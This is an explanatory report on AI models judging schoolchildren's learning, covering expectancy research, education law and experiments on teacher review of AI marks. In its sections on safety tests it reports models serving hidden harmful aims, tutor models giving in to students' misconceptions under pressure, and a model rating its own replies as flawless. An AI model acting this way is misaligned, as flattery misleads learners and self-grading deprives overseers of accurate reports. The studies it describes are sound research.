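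The difference of 3.8 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of it came from the first two grades, where the differences were 15.4 and 9.5 points. Only 19 of the labelled children were in those grades.

The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike criticised the measurements in a 1968 review. One class had an average reasoning IQ score of about 31 before the experiment, which is implausible for children in ordinary lessons. The test was evidently unsuitable for some of the youngest pupils, who also showed the largest effects.

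Later experiments found smaller effects on average. Raudenbush and Bryk (1985) combined 19 of them and estimated an average effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical child from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a typical child to the 66th percentile, when teachers received the false information before meeting the children, but close to zero when they had already known the children for a few weeks.

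In a 2005 review of 35 years of research, Jussim and Harber concluded that self-fulfilling expectations occur in classrooms but usually have small effects, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2. Teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because the expectations are accurate. Self-fulfilling effects may be larger for pupils from stigmatised groups, which adds to the concern about models whose comments change with a pupil's stated background.

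An unsupported report is therefore likely to influence a new teacher's expectations most when the teacher reads it before meeting the child. A teacher who has taught Maya for a term can compare the report with what she has seen. It is less certain how much harm a false report of weakness does, because researchers mostly gave teachers falsely positive information to avoid harming children. These experiments also predate language models, and teachers may trust a model's report more or less than a psychologist's test.

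### Why children are more exposed

Children's knowledge changes quickly. In the fractions study described earlier, the share of children who added numerators and denominators separately fell from 62% in Grade 4 to 22% in Grade 6. If these were the same children, a Grade 4 record of this misconception would be out of date by Grade 6 for about two-thirds of those who had it.

Children also rarely see their records or have the means to challenge them. In Lowell, it took a teacher with access to both the essays and the scores to notice the errors. A ten-year-old would struggle to argue that an essay deserved 6 out of 7, and would find it even harder to challenge a comment such as "lacks confidence", because there may be no piece of work to re-mark.

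Praise can mislead children about how well they are doing, particularly if they assume that it reflects their work. In the Spanish marking study, about half of the models' comments on the weakest answers included praise. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) found that exaggerated praise made children with low self-esteem less likely to choose difficult tasks, although it had the opposite effect on children with high self-esteem. The children in that experiment believed that a person had praised them, so praise from software may have a different effect.

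### Claims about emotion, attention and disability

Schoolwork is weak evidence about a child's emotions or attention. If Maya typed 2/7 for a reason other than misunderstanding the method, giving her more fraction sums would not show whether she was anxious, distracted or in a hurry.

Matt Sornson, Legend.org's co-founder, told The 74 that existing models can assess tone of voice, posture and eye contact in videos of presentations. These may be fair criteria for a speech if the teacher has taught them, but they are poor evidence of what a child feels. In a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues concluded that people are often angry without scowling and may scowl for other reasons. Norms for eye contact also differ between cultures, and many autistic children avoid it. A low score for communication could therefore reflect a child's disability or background.

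A diagnosis needs evidence that a set of answers does not contain. For example, American criteria for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) require symptoms that have lasted at least six months and occur in more than one setting, such as home and school. A model given one exercise has no information about either. It could report that a child left the last five questions blank, which a teacher can check and follow up.

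Even a fairly accurate program would produce many false alarms, because most children do not have the disability it is meant to detect. Suppose 5% of children have a particular reading disability, and a program flags 80% of them and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 children, it would flag 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70% of the flagged children would not have the disability. It would also miss 10 children who do. Such a program might help a school decide which children to assess properly, but reporting its flags as findings would mislead most of the flagged children's families.

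### What child-safety tests cover

Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EduZone*, tested ten language models on 2,639 school scenarios. In each, a simulated student or teacher had a hidden harmful aim, such as getting the model to write an essay for the student to hand in. The researchers counted a failure whenever the model served that aim, even if it added a warning. The models failed on 29.9% of single messages and in 53.6% of conversations where the simulated user adapted to their replies. Overall failure rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 63.1% for the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B.

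The category closest to assessment is unfair grading, where the failure rate was 37.2%. It includes requests to change a grade because parents applied pressure or a student offered a favour. The category tests whether a model will help someone who wants an unfair grade, not whether a grade or a mastery claim is right when the teacher asks honestly. A teacher who wants a full report on Maya from four answers has no harmful aim, so the test would not cover the request.

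A tutor can also harm a learner by agreeing with a mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that this is a safety problem because learners trust tutors and seldom check what they are told. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in conversations where an invented student stated a misconception, then pushed back on the tutor's reply in one of three ways. The table gives the share of replies in which the tutor gave in, with examples adapted to Maya's 2/7.

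| Kind of pressure | What Maya might write | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea from another context | "1 out of 3 and 1 out of 4 makes 2 out of 7" | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | "My notes say to add the tops and the bottoms" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | "Please don't say I'm wrong again" | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The first example is wrong for adding fractions, but it is tempting because it is correct for combining test scores. A good tutor would explain the difference.

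Across 4,529 replies, the models gave way 14.1% of the time, but this rate depends heavily on who judges the replies. Two models judged every reply, and the researchers settled the 530 disagreements, almost always against the tutor. When GPT-5.2 judged its own replies as a tutor, it found no failures. The researchers also checked 98 replies on which the two judges had agreed, and reclassified 10 as failures. If that sample is typical, the overall rate would be about 23%.

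Kasneci and Kasneci also discuss the objections that excessive agreement is a matter of quality rather than safety, that a tutor may be right to follow a class's own conventions, and that blunt correction can discourage a learner. They reply that they do not object to tact, only to endorsing or blurring a misconception under pressure. This answers the objections about convention and tone. Whether "safety" is the right word depends more on lasting harm, which they acknowledge they have not shown.

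This study does not test judgements about learners either, because its designers chose the misconception in advance and the tutor did not have to estimate what the student knew. The two problems can still combine. If a tutor stops disputing Maya's answer of 2/7 and the software logs it as correct, her mistake is recorded as evidence of mastery.

### Weighing the benefits

Marking every essay by hand would require four to five times as many human scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, according to a Texas Education Agency spokesperson quoted by San Angelo LIVE! About 3.2 million pupils took the reading tests in spring 2026, so automated marking saves roughly $5 to $6 per pupil by that estimate.

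Officials also say that automated marking delivers results sooner. The assistant superintendent in Lowell still valued the speed after the errors there, because quick results help schools plan. Quick results from an end-of-year test mainly help with the next year's teaching. Speed is more useful for classroom work, provided the feedback is right, because the child can receive it while still remembering the task.

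In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, teachers who used AI every week estimated that it saved them about six hours a week. The estimate relies on teachers' own impressions and covers all kinds of work, including lesson planning, so it does not measure how much time marking tools save after accounting for the time teachers spend checking their output.

The educational case for automated marking is strongest for open questions, which are harder to guess. Texas brought in its scoring engine after redesigning its tests to include more open questions and fewer multiple-choice ones. With the slip rate used for Maya, a right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 3.6 on a four-option question with a 25% guess rate, and by 18 on an open question with a 5% guess rate. The imperfect marker from the earlier example lowers the factor for the open question to about 6, which is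 still better evidence than a right answer to a perfectly marked multiple-choice question. Cheap marking could therefore help with the shortage of evidence about children like Maya if schools used it to ask more and better questions before making a claim about them.

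## Legal duties and human review

The European Union, England and the United States regulate automated judgements about learners very differently, but many of their rules rely on a person to check the important judgements. The few experiments with teachers suggest that reviewers miss many errors, particularly when they see the machine's answer first.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. In education, the list covers systems intended to:

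- decide admissions or assign people to schools and courses
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assess what level of education a person should receive or will be able to access
- detect cheating in tests.

The second item covers much more than exams. A program that labels Maya "developing" and then chooses her next exercise evaluates a learning outcome and uses it to steer her learning. It would probably count as high-risk even if no teacher ever saw the label.

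The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. One of its examples is a program that checks a teacher's finished marks against that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies. But the exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person from their data, so it probably does not cover a mastery estimate.

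Suppliers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, along with the measure they used. The Act sets no figure and does not define accuracy for a mastery claim. A supplier might therefore declare how closely its system's marks match teachers' marks, which would not show whether learners had mastered the skill.

Suppliers must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. Schools must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell learners about the system. A learner significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

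These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment from the same year, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. State schools may have longer for systems they already use. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys on the proposed amendment, lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities.

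A separate ban on inferring emotions in schools has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice, posture or typing rhythm. The ban therefore does not cover unsupported claims a model makes about Maya's mood based on the content of four typed answers.

### Solely automated decisions

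The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to schools. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The regulation's introductory text adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

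This rule can still apply if a teacher merely clicks "approve" on every label. The European data-protection authorities' guidelines require meaningful human involvement, by a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a mastery score that in practice determines a child's teaching group might count as an automated decision, even if a teacher signs the list.

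The word "significant" excludes most everyday judgements. One extra worksheet or one sentence in a report would rarely count as significant, although a year of such decisions can affect what a child learns.

Parents can still use the GDPR to find out what a judgement is based on. The same court held in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. Maya's parents could therefore normally request both the report and the four answers behind it.

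The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, but they must inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

### England's exam and product rules

Ofqual (2024) does not allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work in the qualifications it regulates. Its rules require human judgement in marking, and it also says that AI marking could be biased, inaccurate and lacking in transparency. It is open to using AI to check human marking. It does not count computer marking as AI when experts have fixed the marking rules in advance.

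Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026. The new version puts more emphasis on innovation and growth, but the regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The ban also covers some marking inside schools and colleges. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, and that the awarding body applies the ban to all its qualifications, including those that a school or college marks itself. The ban does not cover ordinary classwork, end-of-term reports or practice apps, because Ofqual regulates qualifications and national assessments.

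Classroom tools come under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, last updated on 19 January 2026. The standards include sections on filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, mental health and manipulation. According to Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* (2026), the update added a section on cognitive development in response to the risk of "cognitive offload", where pupils rely on the tool to think for them. One section covers design and testing, but none is devoted to the accuracy of a tool's judgements about pupils.

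### American law

In the United States, the main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. It lets parents inspect their child's education records, and a school must grant access within 45 days. Parents can also ask the school to correct inaccurate or misleading information. If the school refuses after a hearing, they can add a statement to the record.

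The Department of Education interprets the right to correction narrowly. Parents can use it to challenge a wrongly recorded fact, but not a grade, an opinion or a substantive decision about the child. If the software wrongly recorded Maya's score as one out of four, her parents could have it corrected. They would have a much weaker case against "does not understand equivalent fractions", which a school could defend as an opinion.

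The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services that collect personal data from children under 13 to get parental consent, which schools can often give on parents' behalf for educational uses. Amended rules that companies had to follow by April 2026 prohibit them from keeping children's data indefinitely, which may limit how long they keep an outdated profile. The law regulates how companies collect and use the data but does not require their conclusions about a child to be correct.

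No federal law requires a person to mark state tests, so the states set their own safeguards. These differ widely, as the Texas and New Jersey examples showed.

The table applies these rules to three possible uses of a label like Maya's.

| What the label decides | European Union | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her next exercise | Probably high-risk from December 2027; too minor for Article 22 | No specific rule | No specific federal rule |
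| A lower teaching group for a year | High-risk from December 2027; Article 22 may apply if no person really decides | Data-protection safeguards may apply | Parents can see the record but probably cannot force a change |
| A public exam or state test result | High-risk from December 2027; Article 22 may apply | A person must take part in marking qualifications | Depends on the state |

In England and the United States, the fewest rules apply to low-stakes judgements, and teachers are more likely to use AI for these. Education Week (2025) reports that 13% of American teachers who use AI had graded low-stakes work with it, and 3% had graded high-stakes work with it.

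Even the EU's broader list depends on what a system is intended to do. If a teacher pastes Maya's answers into a general chatbot and asks for her level, the chatbot's supplier may not have intended that use. The school could then take on the supplier's duties without realising it.

### Experiments with teachers

Few experiments have tested whether teachers catch an AI's mistakes. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a Greek study from June 2026 as some of the first experimental evidence of how expert oversight of AI works in practice.

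In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student exercise with five answers and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which answers were right, so the correct score was easy to work out. Some teachers saw four right answers, worth 8 points, and others saw one, worth 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed score to a colleague or to an AI, then asked each teacher for their own score. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' scores were from the correct one.

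| Proposed score | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points. On average, the teachers therefore removed about half of the error when the proposed score was too harsh and 40% or less when it was too generous. These averages do not show how many teachers caught the mistake, because some may have corrected it fully and others not at all.

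The AI label made a clear difference only for harsh proposed scores, where teachers who saw it ended up 0.3 points further from the correct score than those who saw the other label, after statistical adjustment. This effect is small compared with the error that remained under either label. No group marked the work without a proposed score, so the study cannot show how much the proposals changed the teachers' scores.

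Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI scores partly because they thought the AI was competent. The evidence for this is weaker, because teachers answered the questions about competence after marking, and they rated the colleague more able than the AI in both cases. It is also unclear how well the results apply in classrooms. Real errors are harder to spot than a wrong total beside a checklist, but teachers may take more care with their own pupils than in an online survey.

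A second experiment comes closer to judgements about a learner. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university a set of classroom scenarios. For each scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed tasks. The misleading AI advice was that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement and that the teacher should call on pupils at random. A panel of experts had judged that silence alone was not enough evidence for that conclusion.

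Trainees in one group recorded their own judgements before seeing the AI's advice, and those in another saw the advice first. Both groups received good advice on six scenarios and misleading advice on six. The table gives the results for the 148 trainees left in these two groups after exclusions.

| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: chose the right plan and reason | 53.5% | 37.3% |
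| Misleading advice: copied both the plan and the reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Good advice: chose the right plan and reason | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who saw misleading advice before judging also did worse than a third group that had no AI, while those who judged first did about as well as that group. But those who judged first still changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 10% of cases after seeing misleading advice.

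The trainees who saw the advice first were also more overconfident. With misleading advice, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with 17 for those who judged before seeing it. A teacher's confidence after reading a report is therefore not good evidence that the report is right.

Only one group committed to an answer before seeing the advice, so the groups' procedures differed in more than timing. The participants were trainees, and Yan had edited the misleading advice to make it plausible. Experienced teachers who know the pupil might do better.

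Stronger evidence that reviewers follow wrong suggestions comes from medicine, though it may not apply to teaching. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had sorted images with a biased AI kept making its errors even after the researchers took it away.

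Observations of teachers at work are more encouraging. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reports that teachers on one marking platform edited the AI's feedback, clarified grades and did not treat its output as final. But the study planted no errors for them to find, so the edits show only that the teachers were engaged. A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, is better suited to testing whether teachers catch the AI's errors, because it varies the accuracy of the suggested grades and includes a group of teachers who receive none.

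### Whether routine review is worth the time

Regulators who want a person to decide marks have reasons beyond accuracy. Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He added that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker. Ofqual wrote in Tes, an education magazine, that AI was promising for quality assurance and marker training but nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking.

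Unions have raised similar concerns. The Otago Daily Times article *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* reports a union's warning about AI marking in New Zealand.

Others object that human markers also tire, drift and disagree, so requiring a person for every mark does not guarantee better marks. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a trade body, describes a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and sent low-confidence answers to people. The association still regards human oversight as essential. However, sending low-confidence answers to people catches errors only if wrong marks get low confidence scores, which they often did not in the experiments described earlier.

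Reviewing every judgement can also use up most of the time that the software saves. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) gives the example of a lecturer who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each, a total of 85,000 words read or written. If AI drafts the feedback and the lecturer still reads every essay, they have to read all 85,000 words and save only the effort of composing 10,000 of them. If they read only the drafts, they read 10,000 words but can't tell whether a comment misdescribes the essay.

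The benefit of careful review also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Half of the recommendations in Yan's experiment were misleading. If only one in ten had been, and success rates had otherwise stayed the same, trainees who judged first would have been right 64.0% of the time, compared with 63.3% for those who saw the advice first. A school could reasonably decide that such a small gain was not worth the extra time on every practice exercise. That choice is harder to accept for a decision about a child's teaching group, because judging first still makes a large difference in the cases where the machine is wrong.

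Schools can save time by checking a random sample of mastery claims. If 5% of the claims are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one false claim. Sampling would help a school decide whether to keep using the system, provided the checkers can recognise false claims. It would not protect a child whose report was outside the sample, so it suits decisions that teachers can easily reverse.

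Maya's case is quicker to review than an essay, because her four answers fit beside the label and a teacher can read them in seconds. The time review takes is therefore a weak reason to skip it for short records like hers.

### What a reviewer needs

A teacher cannot judge whether a claim is supported without seeing the evidence for it. The table shows which faults a teacher who had never met Maya could catch in her report as the software displays more information.

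| Shown beside the report | Fault the teacher could now catch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| "3 of 4 correct" | The level rests on very few answers |
| The four sums and her answers | Nothing supports the second misconception, and the sums she got right were the easier ones |
| A list of what the model received | Nothing supports the remark about her attitude |

The last row matters because a teacher might assume that the software recorded timings or repeated attempts. A written explanation from the model cannot replace such records, because the model can invent the explanation too.

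The teacher must also be able to reject a label without choosing another, so the teacher's screen, like the model's form, needs an "insufficient evidence" option. The correction must also reach the stored profile and the program that chooses Maya's next exercise, or the software will keep acting on the rejected label.

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests holding back the AI's decision until the end to reduce automation bias, which fits Yan's results. The software could show the teacher Maya's answers, ask for a quick judgement, and only then reveal the label.

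*Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes that a person mark the work first. The AI then flags questions where its score differs widely from the human one, and another person reviews them. This uses the AI to find human errors, but it doesn't save marking time.

Schools also need to know whether their reviewers catch false claims. They could plant a few in draft reports, count how many the teachers reject, and remove any they miss before the reports go to families. A simpler check is to record how often teachers change a label. If earlier tests found that about 5% of a system's claims were false, a teacher who approves all 360 claims for a class has probably not checked them against the children's answers.
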